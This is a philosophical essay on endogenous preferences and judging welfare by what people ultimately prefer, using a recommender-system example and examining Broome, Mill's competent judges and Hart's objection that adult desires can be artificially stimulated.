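# Endogenous preferences and judging welfare by what a person ultimately prefers

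## What it means to judge welfare by ultimate preferences

Many economists, and some moral philosophers, judge how well a person is doing by what that person prefers. On this approach, one outcome is better for someone than another if he ultimately prefers it, and the judge needs no theory of the good life. The approach has a problem when the thing being judged also shaped the preference. Suppose a man mildly prefers documentaries to short clips, but a video service recommends him only clips for a year. By the end he loves clips and finds documentaries dull, and if asked whether the recommendations harmed him, he will sincerely say no. Had the service recommended documentaries instead, he would now love documentaries and think a year of clips a poor use of his evenings. Because his answer depends on which feed he got, it is hard to see how it could settle which feed was better for him.

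The difficulty is much older than video. John Stuart Mill relied heavily on what adults want for themselves, and a century later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that outside influence can artificially stimulate adults' desires. Recommender systems raise the problem again because, as Khosrowi and Beck (2026) observe in *Like It or Not*, the literature mostly describes them as estimating what users prefer and picking good items on that basis.

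### Preferences, welfare judgements and endogenous preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It belongs to a person and ranks options rather than describing them. Because it always compares two options, a man can want both feeds and still prefer one.

A welfare judgement also compares two things, but it claims that X is better *for* a particular person than Y. Anyone can make such a judgement about anyone. It may differ from the person's own preference, since people care about more than themselves. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the view that preferences in economics are "total" evaluations, which include everything the person thinks relevant. A woman who gives her brother a kidney prefers, in total, to give it, but it doesn't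 follow that the operation is good for her. The discussion below covers only preferences about one's own life.

A preference is endogenous when the choice, institution or system under evaluation produced or altered it. The standard survey, *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles 1998), collects evidence that markets, firms and other economic institutions shape tastes and values as well as allocating goods. Bowles distinguishes this from the more familiar effect of incentives on behaviour. A tax on sugar may cut soft drink sales without changing how much anyone likes the drinks; people respond to the price and return to their old habits if the tax is removed. A preference has changed only if the new preference also explains what the person does in situations unlike the one that produced it. The viewer would show such a change by seeking out clips on a friend's television, where no one recommends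 him anything.

Such changes can happen without persuasion. One mechanism Bowles lists is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they encounter often. He also cites experiments by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, who gave people sets of tasks for under four hours and found that their attitudes shifted even on matters that did not come up in the tasks, such as family life. Bowles argues that when a policy changes preferences, economists must account for that change to predict the policy's consequences accurately and evaluate them coherently.

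An endogenous preference is not necessarily a bad one. Adults acquire almost all their likings, apart from a few inborn ones such as the liking for sweetness, so a rule that discarded all acquired tastes would leave almost nothing to judge by. Whether a preference is endogenous also depends on what is being evaluated. If the viewer got his liking for documentaries from his father, it is endogenous to his upbringing, and an evaluation of the upbringing would have to take that into account, though an evaluation of the video service need not.

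### Three senses of "ultimate"

Judging welfare by preferences requires deciding which preference is decisive, since no one thinks that every passing preference determines what is good for a person. Writers have used "ultimately prefers" in at least three senses.

In one sense, an ultimate preference is a preference about ends rather than means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of a person who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. He loses his preference for the window once someone corrects this mistake. Another person jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. His preference concerns an end, and learning that he will fall need not change it. If the viewer likes documentaries only because he wants to learn some history, and clips turn out to teach him more, then clips served his ultimate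 preference in this sense all along.

An "ultimate" preference can also mean the final one in time, which a person holds after experiencing the alternatives. Mill famously appealed to this standard when he deferred to people who had known both of two pleasures. The standard is attractive because someone who has tried only one of two things is poorly placed to rank them. But trying a thing can change the taste by which a person judges it, and then the order and length of the trials matter too. A viewer who watches clips for a year and then documentaries for a year may end up with different preferences than if he had watched the documentaries first.

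In the remaining sense, an ultimate preference is one that the person endorses on reflection. Philosophers often define this hypothetically. Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the preferences he would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia notes a drawback, which is that there is no easy way to work out these idealised preferences from someone's actual ones. People can also reflect on their own tastes. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes to the same degree. One is content with his taste for fine food, while the other would trade his for a taste for music if he could.

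The second gourmand shows how the senses of "ultimately prefers" can conflict. Suppose he has eaten well and heard plenty of music, and after experiencing both he prefers dinner to the concert. On reflection, he would rather be the sort of person who preferred the concert. So the claim that he "ultimately prefers" one or the other is indefinite until we specify which sense we mean.

### The test for harmful recommendations

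With these terms in hand it is possible to state the test on which much of the later argument turns:

> A recommendation harms a person if it leaves them with an outcome that they ultimately disprefer to what they would otherwise have had.

To disprefer X to Y is to prefer Y to X. The baseline is what the person *would otherwise have had*, which may differ a good deal from what he had before. If a viewer falls ill in March, his year will probably be worse than the last one whatever the service recommends, and that decline does not count as harm from the recommendation. A viewer who ends the year quite content may still have suffered harm, if without the recommendation he would have had something he ultimately prefers. If he would have found the same clips by himself, the recommendation made no difference and did no harm. The test concerns only outcomes, so a dishonest recommendation that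 happens to leave someone better off is not harmful by this standard, though it may be wrong in many other ways.

We can now add numbers to the example of the man with the video service. They represent how strongly he favours each kind of viewing at the time he is asked. We assume that without one feed, he would have had the other.

| When the viewer gives the values | Documentaries | Short clips |
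|---|---|---|
| Before any recommendation | 6 | 4 |
| After a year of clips | 2 | 9 |
| After a year of documentaries | 8 | 3 |

The top row gives his starting preferences. Either of the other two rows may become his resulting preferences, depending on what the service recommends. If it recommends clips, he is worse off by his starting preferences, which favour documentaries by 6 to 4, but does very well by his resulting preferences, which favour clips by 9 to 2. If it recommends documentaries, he does well by both his starting preferences and his resulting ones, which favour documentaries by 8 to 3.

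So if we judge by the man's resulting preferences, neither feed can harm him. The service passes the test whichever feed it picks, because the feed is powerful enough to change his taste to match. That is an odd reason to pass a test of harm. Judging by his starting preferences favours documentaries, but it lets a mild preference he no longer has override a strong one he does have. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who want interventions to leave people better off as judged by themselves, must also choose whether the earlier or the later self does the judging.

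Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's tastes stay fixed, from extended preferences, which rank situations together with the tastes that go with them. The viewer's starting preferences, the 6 and the 4, are limited. But he faces a choice between a year of clips as a man who comes to love clips and a year of documentaries as a man who comes to love documentaries. We can't tell from the 6 and the 4 whether he would dread becoming the clip lover, or whether he might not mind because he would enjoy himself more that way.

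### Comparing 9 with 8

The year of clips ends with a 9 for what he is watching and the year of documentaries with an 8. Concluding from this that the clips were slightly better for him assumes that the strengths of different preferences at different times can be compared on a single scale, which the rankings themselves don't provide.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows why with a case of the same structure. Imagine that comfort is addictive: the more of it a person has, the more weight he gives it against excitement. Write *c* for comfort and *e* for excitement as things he might prefer, and *h* for the comfort he actually has, which fixes his taste. His preferences then fit the formula

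*U* = (*h*/100) log *c* + (1 − *h*/100) log *e*.

A person living with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement prefers that life to the reverse. A person living with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement prefers *that* life. Each approves of what he has, like the viewer. To find out which life is better overall, one might put the actual comfort of each life into the formula and compare the results. But dividing the formula by *h*/100 gives another,

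*V* = log *c* + (100/*h* − 1) log *e*,

which represents exactly the same preferences, because for any given taste it ranks every pair of lives in the same order. The two formulas disagree about the overall comparison. The first makes the lives exactly equal; the second, with natural logarithms, puts the exciting life ahead by about 9.8 to 6.6. Since both are equally faithful to what the person prefers at each time, neither can tell anyone which life is better for him.

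The same is true of the two feeds. Doubling the bottom row of the table, to 16 and 6, doesn't change the documentary lover's ranking, but documentaries now win by 16 to 9. Setting the favoured feed at 1 and the other at 0 in each row produces a tie. Broome found the mistake in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari, which counted any rise in a drinker's later utility as a gain to him, even when it came about only because earlier drinking had changed his taste.

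Broome has no doubt that people can compare the wellbeing of different persons, but he argues that the basis for the comparison must come from somewhere other than the preferences. Anyone who says the clips are better by 9 to 8 has brought in a common scale, perhaps a measure of enjoyment, and should say what it is.

### Learning, changed taste and loss of self-control

In the table, the viewer's taste is assumed to have changed. In practice this is hard to establish, because at least two other things produce the same record of rising hours spent on clips.

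He may have learned something. Perhaps he had seen only bad clips, rated the whole kind at 4 on that evidence, and then discovered that good ones suited his existing tastes. In that case, his beliefs changed while his basic evaluations stayed the same, so the later preference is the better guide to his welfare.

Or the viewer may be failing to control himself. He still thinks documentaries are the better way to spend an evening and means to watch one, but at one in the morning he is on his fortieth clip. His evaluation has not changed with his behaviour, so it would be a mistake to infer a new preference from the hours he spends on clips. By that evaluation, the feed may well be harming him. This description assumes that a preference is something other than a pattern of choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states.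 If Samuelson were right, it would make no sense to say that the viewer chooses something other than what he prefers.

In a true change of taste, the viewer comes to value the two things differently, though he had no false belief about clips for experience to correct and does not regret watching them. The cases leave different evidence. A man who is losing a struggle for self-control may pay for software to block the feed, while one who has only learned something could have reached his new ranking sooner from an accurate description. Real viewers are no doubt often a mixture. But only a change of taste leaves two sincere, well-informed rankings and no obvious basis for choosing between them.

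### Evidence of welfare, or welfare itself

How much trouble this makes depends on how preferences relate to welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, since people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They instead take preferences to be evidence of welfare, because people tend to know a fair amount about what is good for them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for the opposing view that welfare consists in the satisfaction of suitably informed preferences.

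On the evidential view, the viewer's new liking for clips is evidence of what is good for him, and the worry is that a year of watching clips has made that evidence less reliable. One can then ask whether the year made him a better or worse judge of his own good, and give his opinion less weight if it made him worse. But this requires an idea of his good that does not come from his preferences, because otherwise nobody could tell when his preferences are misleading evidence. Judging welfare by preferences was attractive largely because it seemed not to need such an idea.

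If preferences constitute welfare, there is no separate fact about welfare that they could measure wrongly. Provided that his preference is informed and concerns his own life, clips are better than documentaries for the man who rates them 9 to 2, and the feed that changed his taste changed what is good for him. That may be true, but it does not settle whether he is better off than he would have been if he had still preferred documentaries. Endogenous preferences are therefore the harder problem for the constitutive view, and information alone cannot solve it, since both versions of the man may be fully informed.

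A welfare judgement does not by itself justify interference. Weak paternalism permits interfering with a person for his own good only when something impairs his decision, such as a drug or a blow to the head. Strong paternalism permits it even when his decision is unimpaired. *Paternalism*, an encyclopedia.com entry on medical ethics, attributes this distinction to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead uses "weak" for interference with people's means and "strong" for interference with their ends. In Feinberg's sense, weak paternalism does not permit interfering with a viewer who knows just what a year of clips will do to his tastes and chooses, unimpaired, to watch them, even if the clips are bad for him.

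## What Mill held about preference and welfare

John Stuart Mill (1806–73), the English philosopher and economist, would also have left that viewer alone, but he would not have simply accepted the man's judgment that clips are worth a year of evenings. Mill believed that some people are much better judges of pleasure than others, but that society should hardly ever force an adult to live by a better judge's opinion. The term "ultimate preference" comes from an interpretation of Mill. He himself wrote of a "decided preference" and attached several conditions to it.

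### The competent judges

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill answers the complaint that a philosophy that treats pleasure as the only final good is fit for swine. He accepts that happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain, but he argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that humans are capable of some that a pig is not, such as those of the intellect and the imagination. To judge which of two pleasures is better, he proposes asking people who have experienced both.

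Mill requires more of his judges than having tried both pleasures. They must be equally able to appreciate and enjoy the two, and he later adds that they need habits of self-consciousness and self-observation. Someone who slept through the only opera they attended would not qualify to judge opera. The fool and the pig may well prefer their own way of life, but they do not qualify because they know only one side of the question. The judges must also set aside any feeling that they ought to prefer one pleasure, and any further consequences of it. A viewer who picks documentaries because he thinks they are improving, or because they help him at work, has not expressed the kind of preference Mill is asking about.

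If all or almost all such judges decidedly prefer one pleasure, Mill concludes that it is the more desirable of the two. If they prefer it so strongly that they choose it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, he concludes that it is higher in *quality*. Some commentators infer that the smallest quantity of a higher pleasure outweighs any quantity of a lower one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, this view is too implausible to attribute to him, since he offers the refusal to trade only as a sufficient condition of higher quality. He says very little about how to weigh quality against quantity in other cases.

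When people who have experienced both pleasures disagree about which is better, Mill treats the majority's judgment as final. He argues that we have no other way to compare even quantities of pleasure or pain, since we can learn which of two pains is sharper only by asking people who have felt both. This is a good reason to consult experienced people, but it does not show that most of them cannot be mistaken, or that what most of them prefer is best for the rest.

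Mill calls it an unquestionable fact that people who know and can enjoy both higher and lower pleasures prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. He cites no study and relies on the claim that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is better satisfied. He explains this refusal by a sense of dignity. But the intelligent person has not usually tried being a contented fool, so by Mill's own rule that a judge must have experienced both alternatives, his refusal should count for rather little. The comparison works better for pleasures that one person can have in the same week, such as reading a novel and eating a good dinner.

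Even when Mill's competent judges all agree, they are ranking kinds of pleasure, which does not settle what is better for a particular person. If they all prefer string quartets to card games, an evening of quartets may still not be better for a man who cannot follow them. We would also have to know whether he could come to enjoy them, and Mill thought the man himself knew most about his own feelings.

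### Why Mill would not compel anyone

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may coerce a person, by law or public pressure, only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is a reason to argue with him, persuade him or plead with him, but not to compel him.

Part of Mill's case is that each person knows his own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else can. The economist Ramzi Mabsout (2021), in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist*, takes this to be Mill's strongest argument. Mill himself says the strongest argument is that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He thinks people who condemn someone else's pleasures mostly consult their own tastes. He also argues that fitting a man with a way of life is no easier than fitting him with boots, which must be made to his measure or chosen from a whole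 warehouse. If a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, Mill says, his own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself.

Still, a person is no authority on pleasures he has never tried. A chess player may know that chess is worth learning without knowing whether his neighbour has the patience for it. In the chapter of *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) on the limits of laissez-faire, Mill remarks that the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation. As Mabsout notes, Mill allows in the same work that a consumer may be the best judge of a commodity, with numerous exceptions. Schooling is a natural exception, because a lack of interest among people who never went to school is poor evidence of what it would be worth to them.

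In his best-known example, from the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill argues that a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If there is a danger of an accident but no certainty, however, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

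The man at the bridge, like the one at the window who expects to float, is mistaken only about a means, and the bystander serves his end. Mabsout connects the case with Thaler and Sunstein's as-judged-by-themselves test, since the man is better off by his own judgement. He is, but the case is easy because he wanted to keep out of the river both before and after the bystander grabbed him, so the rescue did not create the preference by which we judge it. We can therefore learn little from it about an intervention that changes what a person wants.

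Mill also held that the law should not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery. In a passage Mabsout quotes, Mill explains that we normally leave voluntary choices alone because a man's choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at least endurable, to him". By selling himself, he gives up all his later choices, and so defeats the purpose for which others respected his freedom. Because Mill does not argue here that the slave will be miserable, his argument would hold even if the slave grew content. This matters because slavery might have produced that contentment. Mabsout reports that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin applied the same reasoning to drug abuse that destroys a person's ability to make reasoned choices. A viewer who can turn off the television is in a very different position, but the slavery case shows that Mill would sometimes protect a person's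 power to choose without asking how satisfied he would be with the result.

### Mabsout's Mill

Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden draw opposite policy conclusions from behavioural economics, but both take Mill for an opponent of paternalism. Mabsout thinks they overlook how much interference Mill allowed. By "soft" paternalism, Mabsout means measures for a person's own good that leave the choice open and cost little to refuse, which is not what Feinberg meant by weak paternalism. Mabsout lists five exceptions to Mill's principle:

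- Others may advise, warn and press a person about his own affairs.
- They may punish self-indulgence that harms his dependants or breaks his obligations.
- The principle does not cover people without full use of their reason, or societies without free discussion.
- A bystander may seize a man who does not know that the bridge is unsafe.
- Nobody may bind himself to slavery.

The list changes the usual picture less than it might seem to. Mill's principle forbids compulsion, so it never ruled out advice, and punishing a drunkard who neglects his children is for the children's sake. Mabsout has a stronger case with warnings. Mill wanted sellers to label poisons because, he argued, a buyer cannot wish not to know what he has bought. He would probably have thought less of a default that works because nobody notices it, since he held that people develop their judgement by choosing. Mabsout raises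 this difficulty and replies that people often delegate decisions to waiters and doctors, and that many nudges do inform. But a person steered by a default may not have made any choice, even the choice to delegate.

Mill came closest to the problem of manufactured wants when he discussed gambling houses. In another passage Mabsout quotes, he says that society may try to exclude the influence of people who profit from what they urge on others, at least where the state believes that what they promote is wrong. He would let people gamble in private but not in public gambling houses. Then, doubting that a ban could work, he settles for houses that operate in secrecy, which Mabsout calls "neither here nor there". Mabsout sees similar thinking in British policy after 1961, when the law allowed betting shops on the assumption that gambling cannot be stopped but should not be encouraged. This policy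 led to the concept of "unstimulated demand". Mill therefore partly anticipated Hart's objection that adult desires can be artificially stimulated, but he treated persuasion by people who profit from it as a boundary case.

### Pleasure, preference or self-development

Mill's texts support at least three accounts of how the preferences of competent judges bear on welfare.

On the evidential reading, pleasure makes a life go well, and preferences are evidence of what brings pleasure. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that the sole evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that "desirable" means worthy of desire, and that Mill had confused this with what people are capable of desiring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is stronger than Moore allowed if Mill meant that desire is defeasible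 evidence. Mill uses the word "evidence" again in the passage on slavery. The evidential reading also explains why he wants experienced judges, since people's preferences are better evidence about pleasures they have experienced.

On the constitutive reading, what a suitably placed person prefers *is* what is better for him. Mill says there is only one possible answer to the question of what he means by quality in pleasures, and his answer is a preference. That sounds more like a definition than evidence, and his claim that the judges' verdict cannot be appealed fits this reading. Mabsout cites Mill's bridge example in support of a related view, that welfare depends on informed desires. The majority rule is harder to reconcile with the constitutive reading. If one judge in ten prefers the pleasure that the other nine rank lower, and knows both equally well, the reading implies that he is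 right about his own welfare. The other nine's preferences would have no bearing on it, so it would be odd to let them outvote him.

The self-development reading treats character as most important. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asks what more anyone could say for a state of affairs than that it brings people closer to the best they can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several commentators, including Brink and Nussbaum, who doubt that Mill remained a hedonist and think that by happiness he meant flourishing. His remark about the uncultivated and his ranking of Socrates dissatisfied above a fool satisfied support their reading. But he also states plainly that all desirable things are desirable for the pleasure in them or the pleasure they lead to, which counts against it. The encyclopedia favors the hedonist interpretation. A hedonist can say that some pleasures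 are better because of how they feel, and that a person's character affects what he can feel.

The evidential reading probably has the best support, but Mill brings it close to the constitutive one. He claims in *Utilitarianism* that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, so that nobody can desire anything except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. The two readings still differ slightly, because the idea of a thing may be pleasant and the thing itself a disappointment. Experience corrects such mistakes, but not when it has changed the person's taste, because he then finds the thing as pleasant as he expected.

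### How people come to want things

Mill knew that people acquire most of their desires. He was an associationist, who thought ideas become joined in the mind when people repeatedly meet them together. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he gives the example of money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it will buy, but the association with those things grows so strong that some people come to want to possess money more than to use it. Their desire for money keeps growing while their desire for the things it buys falls off. He thinks virtue begins the same way, as a means to pleasure and protection from pain, and becomes part of a person's happiness once that person loves it for itself.

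Mill regards such desires as genuine and thinks life would be poor without them, because acquired pleasures can last longer than primitive ones and be more intense. He recommends producing some of them. To give someone the will to be virtuous, he says, others must make him think of virtue as pleasant or of its absence as painful. When we evaluate this teaching, the pupil's love of virtue is an endogenous preference, because the teaching produces it. Mill can still approve of the teaching because it promotes the general happiness. But this does not show that the pupil himself is better off, and his later enthusiasm for virtue can hardly show it either.

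Mill is more suspicious of habit. People may keep doing what they no longer desire, or may desire something only because they are used to willing it, and Mill says that if something results from habit, that is no reason to presume it good in itself. He could therefore discount the behaviour of a viewer who watches clips every evening without enjoying them much, but not that of a viewer who loves them.

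People can also lose desires, or the capacity for them. In the chapter on competent judges, Mill considers the objection that many people start out with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble but grow indolent with age, and so seem to know both kinds of pleasure and choose the lower. Mill answers that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they turned to the lower ones. He calls this capacity "a very tender plant" and says it dies merely because a young person's work and company do not exercise it. Such people take to lower pleasures because they have access to no others or can no longer enjoy them. Later writers would call some of these preferences adaptive. Mill distinguishes them from cases of weakness, in which a person chooses the nearer good while knowing it is less valuable.

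In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill complains that his contemporaries ask what people of their station usually do, and that it does not occur to them to have any inclination except for what is customary. He writes that a person has a character only if his desires are his own, meaning that they express his own nature as his own culture has developed and modified it. A person without such desires has no more character than a steam-engine. Mill therefore allows that a desire can have outside causes, such as culture, and still be a person's own, but it is hard to say which causes allow this.

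The difficulty is greatest in *The Subjection of Women*, where Mill discusses wishes that women were brought up to have. Marriage in his time deprived a wife of property and legal personhood and required her to obey her husband. Mill held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that preparing for and living in such a marriage gave women constrained and submissive personalities. He argued that no one could safely say women's characters would differ from men's at all if women had not been given an "artificial bent". If a Victorian wife sincerely said she preferred to obey, her preference would be weak evidence that obedience was good for her, because the institution being judged had helped to produce it. Many such wives would also have failed Mill's test for competent judges, because they had never lived on equal terms with a man.

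Mill compares human nature to a tree that must grow according to its inward forces. But he was also an associationist and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that character is wholly a product of upbringing. If so, no part of a person is untrained, and a desire can't be his own by virtue of coming from such a part. Perhaps it is his own if he arrived at it through his choices and experiments rather than by copying his neighbours. That would fit Mill's praise of choosing, but it leaves open how much choosing is enough when other people have arranged the options.

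### A verdict fixed by the order of experience

Mill's conditions rule out judges who lack experience, but experience can itself produce the preference a judge reports. Two men might both begin with the viewer's mild preference for documentaries. One watches clips for a year and comes to love them, as the viewer did. He then watches documentaries attentively for a year and ends at 8 for clips and 4 for documentaries. The other watches documentaries for a year, then clips for a year, and ends at 7 for documentaries and 5 for clips. After a year with each, both men clearly prefer whichever they watched first.

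Mill would probably say that the man who prefers clips has lost part of his capacity for documentaries, and so is not equally able to enjoy both. That may be true, but we need evidence of the loss apart from his preference. Otherwise, the test disqualifies anyone who prefers the lower pleasure. Suppose he follows the documentaries without effort, remembers them and can explain what their admirers see in them, but likes clips more. If Mill still counts this difference in liking as a lost capacity, he must apply the same rule to the man who prefers documentaries, who may have lost some of his capacity for clips. The rule could then exclude everyone with a decided preference, even though Mill's test relies on the judges' decided preferences to rank the pleasures.

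Taking a majority makes the problem worse. Suppose that a hundred people go through both years, all of them qualify as judges, and each ends up preferring whichever pleasure came first. If eighty start with clips, clips win by 80 to 20, and documentaries win by the same margin if eighty start with those. Whoever arranges the order of the trials can therefore decide which pleasure the majority calls more desirable, even though every judge is sincere and experienced.

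The three readings of Mill deal with this differently. If preferences are evidence of pleasure, both men may be reporting accurately, since the order changed what each of them enjoys. To say which order gave more pleasure, we would have to compare intensities between the two men, and for that Mill can only refer us back to the experienced judges. If preferences constitute welfare, there are two rankings and no basis for choosing between them. On the self-development reading, we can choose by asking which order left a man with more active faculties and a character more his own. But then his preference no longer settles the question, and someone else must defend a view of what it means to develop well.

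Mill's test is still useful when people who met two pleasures in different orders all end up preferring the same one. The order cannot explain their agreement, so their verdict is much better evidence than that of judges who all had the same history. Mill's confidence in the higher pleasures amounts to a prediction that judges would agree in this way. They might agree that reading is better than idleness, for example. But where the verdict changes with the order, as it does for these two men, Mill's judges cannot tell us which feed was better.

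## Hart's objection that adult desires can be artificially stimulated

H. L. A. Hart (1907–92) made his objection to Mill in a single sentence of *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), during a dispute about what the criminal law may punish. The sentence has been remembered longer than most of the dispute, but which arguments it can support depends on why Hart wrote it.

### Why Hart needed paternalism

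In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, objected that a society may use the criminal law to protect its shared morality, just as it uses the law against treason. Hart, then a professor at Oxford, sided with the committee. Wall (2023) calls their exchange a high point in the modern debate over the enforcement of morality.

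Hart argued against legal moralism. Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, defines this as the view that the state can legitimately prohibit conduct because it is inherently immoral, even if it neither harms nor offends anyone, including the person who does it.

Devlin thought existing law already worked this way, and his best example was consent. With some exceptions, such as rape, English criminal law did not accept the victim's consent as a defence. Someone who killed an invalid at her request was still a murderer. Devlin argued that if the law existed to protect the individual, she could decline the protection. Since she could not, the law must be enforcing a moral principle about the sanctity of life.

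*HUL 360*, a philosophy course packet (Burra, 2018), reprints an extract containing Hart's answer. He pointed out that the rule could also be explained as a way of protecting people against themselves. Hart considered such paternalism a perfectly coherent policy and thought mid-century law was full of it. For instance, the law punished people who supplied narcotics to adults without a prescription, and Hart thought it dogmatic to insist that its only aim was to punish the seller's wickedness.

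This put Hart at odds with Mill, whom he otherwise largely followed. Mill had objected to restrictions on the sale of drugs because they interfere with the buyer's liberty, and Hart remarks that such protests may now seem fantastic. He thinks this is because people no longer believe so firmly that individuals know their own interests best, and have become more aware of how little an apparently free choice can mean. A person may choose or consent without enough reflection, or without appreciating the consequences. He may be pursuing a passing desire, or be in a predicament that clouds his judgement. He may act under an inner compulsion, or under pressure from others too subtle to prove in court.

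Hart suggests that Mill's fear of paternalism rests on a mistaken picture of the normal human being. Mill gives this person the psychology of someone in middle age, with desires that are "relatively fixed, not liable to be artificially stimulated by external influences". This person also knows what he wants and what makes him happy, and pursues these things when he can.

### The argument step by step

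Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* quotes Hart's sentence as an attack on one particular part of Mill's case. On Dworkin's reconstruction, Mill first places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrain another person. He then argues that compelling a person for his own good either fails to advance his interests or does more harm than good. Hart attacks the claim that supports this, which is Mill's view that people know their own interests best. His argument runs roughly as follows:

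1. Mill's ban on paternalism depends on the claim that adults are the best judges of their own interests.
2. That claim is true of a person only if his desires are fairly settled, he knows what will satisfy him, and he acts on that knowledge.
3. Many adults fail to meet these conditions, at least some of the time.
4. When they fail, their choice or consent is weak evidence of what is in their interest.
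5. So the law may sometimes protect people from harm to which they consent.

Hart cites no studies for the third premise, but it is hard to deny, and Mill allowed exceptions of this sort in his economics. The first premise is more doubtful. Dworkin finds a separate argument in *On Liberty*, that coercing someone for his own good denies his standing as an independent person, and that being able to choose is good however unwise the choice. Hart's sentence does not answer this argument, because someone who often misjudges his interests still has that standing.

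The fifth step also does not follow from the fourth, because Parliament may be an even worse judge of what a shopper needs than the shopper is. Hart does not reply to Mill's warning that when the public interferes, it will probably do so wrongly. Pope (2002), though sympathetic to Hart's conclusion, concedes in the dissertation *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that Hart gave little argument for it.

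Even if every step of Hart's argument is right, it supports less than he wanted. His list describes impaired choices, so it supports weak paternalism. But his modified version of Mill's principle would let the law prevent people from harming others even when the victims consent, whether or not their consent was impaired. That is strong paternalism, at least where the invalid who asks to die is calm and well informed. Pope therefore counts Hart among the defenders of strong paternalism.

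### Poor judges, or no fixed standard

Hart's sentence may seem to support both the conclusion that people are poor judges of their own interests and the quite different conclusion that their desires are not a fixed standard by which anyone could judge those interests. Both count against the idea that each person knows his own interests best, but the first assumes that there is something for him to get wrong.

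Suppose a woman goes to a trade fair, watches an hour's demonstration of a bread machine, and buys one. By the following weekend she has lost interest and put it in a cupboard. The demonstrator stimulated a desire in her, but throughout she also wanted to save for a holiday and keep her kitchen clear. The purchase was a mistake judged by those lasting desires, and a friend who knew her well could have told her so at the time.

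Suppose instead that she takes to baking. She gets up early to do it, despises shop bread, and would be sorry to lose the machine. Without the demonstration, she would have gone on the holiday, enjoyed it, and never thought about bread. Her friend can no longer simply say that she misjudged her interests. She wasted her money if we judge by what she wanted before the demonstration, but spent it well if we judge by what she wants now. Her friend may know her perfectly and still have no way to choose between these judgments.

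Hart argues that people can be poor judges of their own interests. He introduces his list by describing a decline in the belief that people know their own interests best, and most of the items on it are ways a choice can fail to reflect what is good for the chooser. His defence of paternalism also needs this conclusion, rather than the conclusion that there is no fixed standard for judging a person's interests. Without such a standard, a legislator who banned a drug for the buyer's sake would have to say whether he meant the desires the buyer had before trying it, has now, or will have after some years without it. That problem is at least as serious for Hart's paternalism as for Mill's defence of free choice.

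The conclusion about standards follows from Hart's sentence only if we add four claims that he does not make. The first is that a person's interests depend on her desires. If they depend on her health or enjoyment instead, a stimulated desire is just worse evidence about her interests. The second is that the influence changed what she values, rather than giving her a false belief or a passing urge. The third is that neither her old desires nor her new ones are the better standard for judging her interests. The fourth is that the influence is itself what we are trying to evaluate.

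Still, Hart identified a problem that the usual discussion of ignorance and impulse leaves out. He raises artificial stimulation in his description of the person Mill had in mind, not in his list of defective choices. In that description, he mentions having fixed desires separately from knowing what one wants. An adult could know exactly what he wants throughout his life and still want different things by the end of it because of what others had done to him.

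### Whether Hart can still reject moralism

The philosopher Heta Häyry argues that Hart was right to accept some paternalistic laws and reject moralistic ones, but for the wrong reason. She thinks that once he defends paternalism by saying that individuals do not know their own interests best, he cannot consistently reject moralistic laws.

Hart has already said that a person's view of his own interests may deserve little weight, and a moralist could use this against him. The moralist says that a homosexual life is bad for the men who lead it, and that their desires are too strong for them to see this. Hart would like to answer that the men themselves are content, but the moralist can claim that this is one of the cases where a person's own view deserves little weight.

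A moralist in Feinberg's sense wants to punish immorality even where it harms nobody. The man in this example claims that it harms those who practise it, so he is a paternalist, and Hart can reply that he is mistaken about what harms people and that a widely shared moral opinion is no evidence of harm. Häyry's claim is therefore too strong, since Hart can consistently accept paternalist reasons and reject moralist ones. But to keep the law away from these men, Hart has to say which supposed harms count. His examples concern death, injury and narcotics, and he does not explain why a legislator who may protect a man's body from his own choices may not also protect his character.

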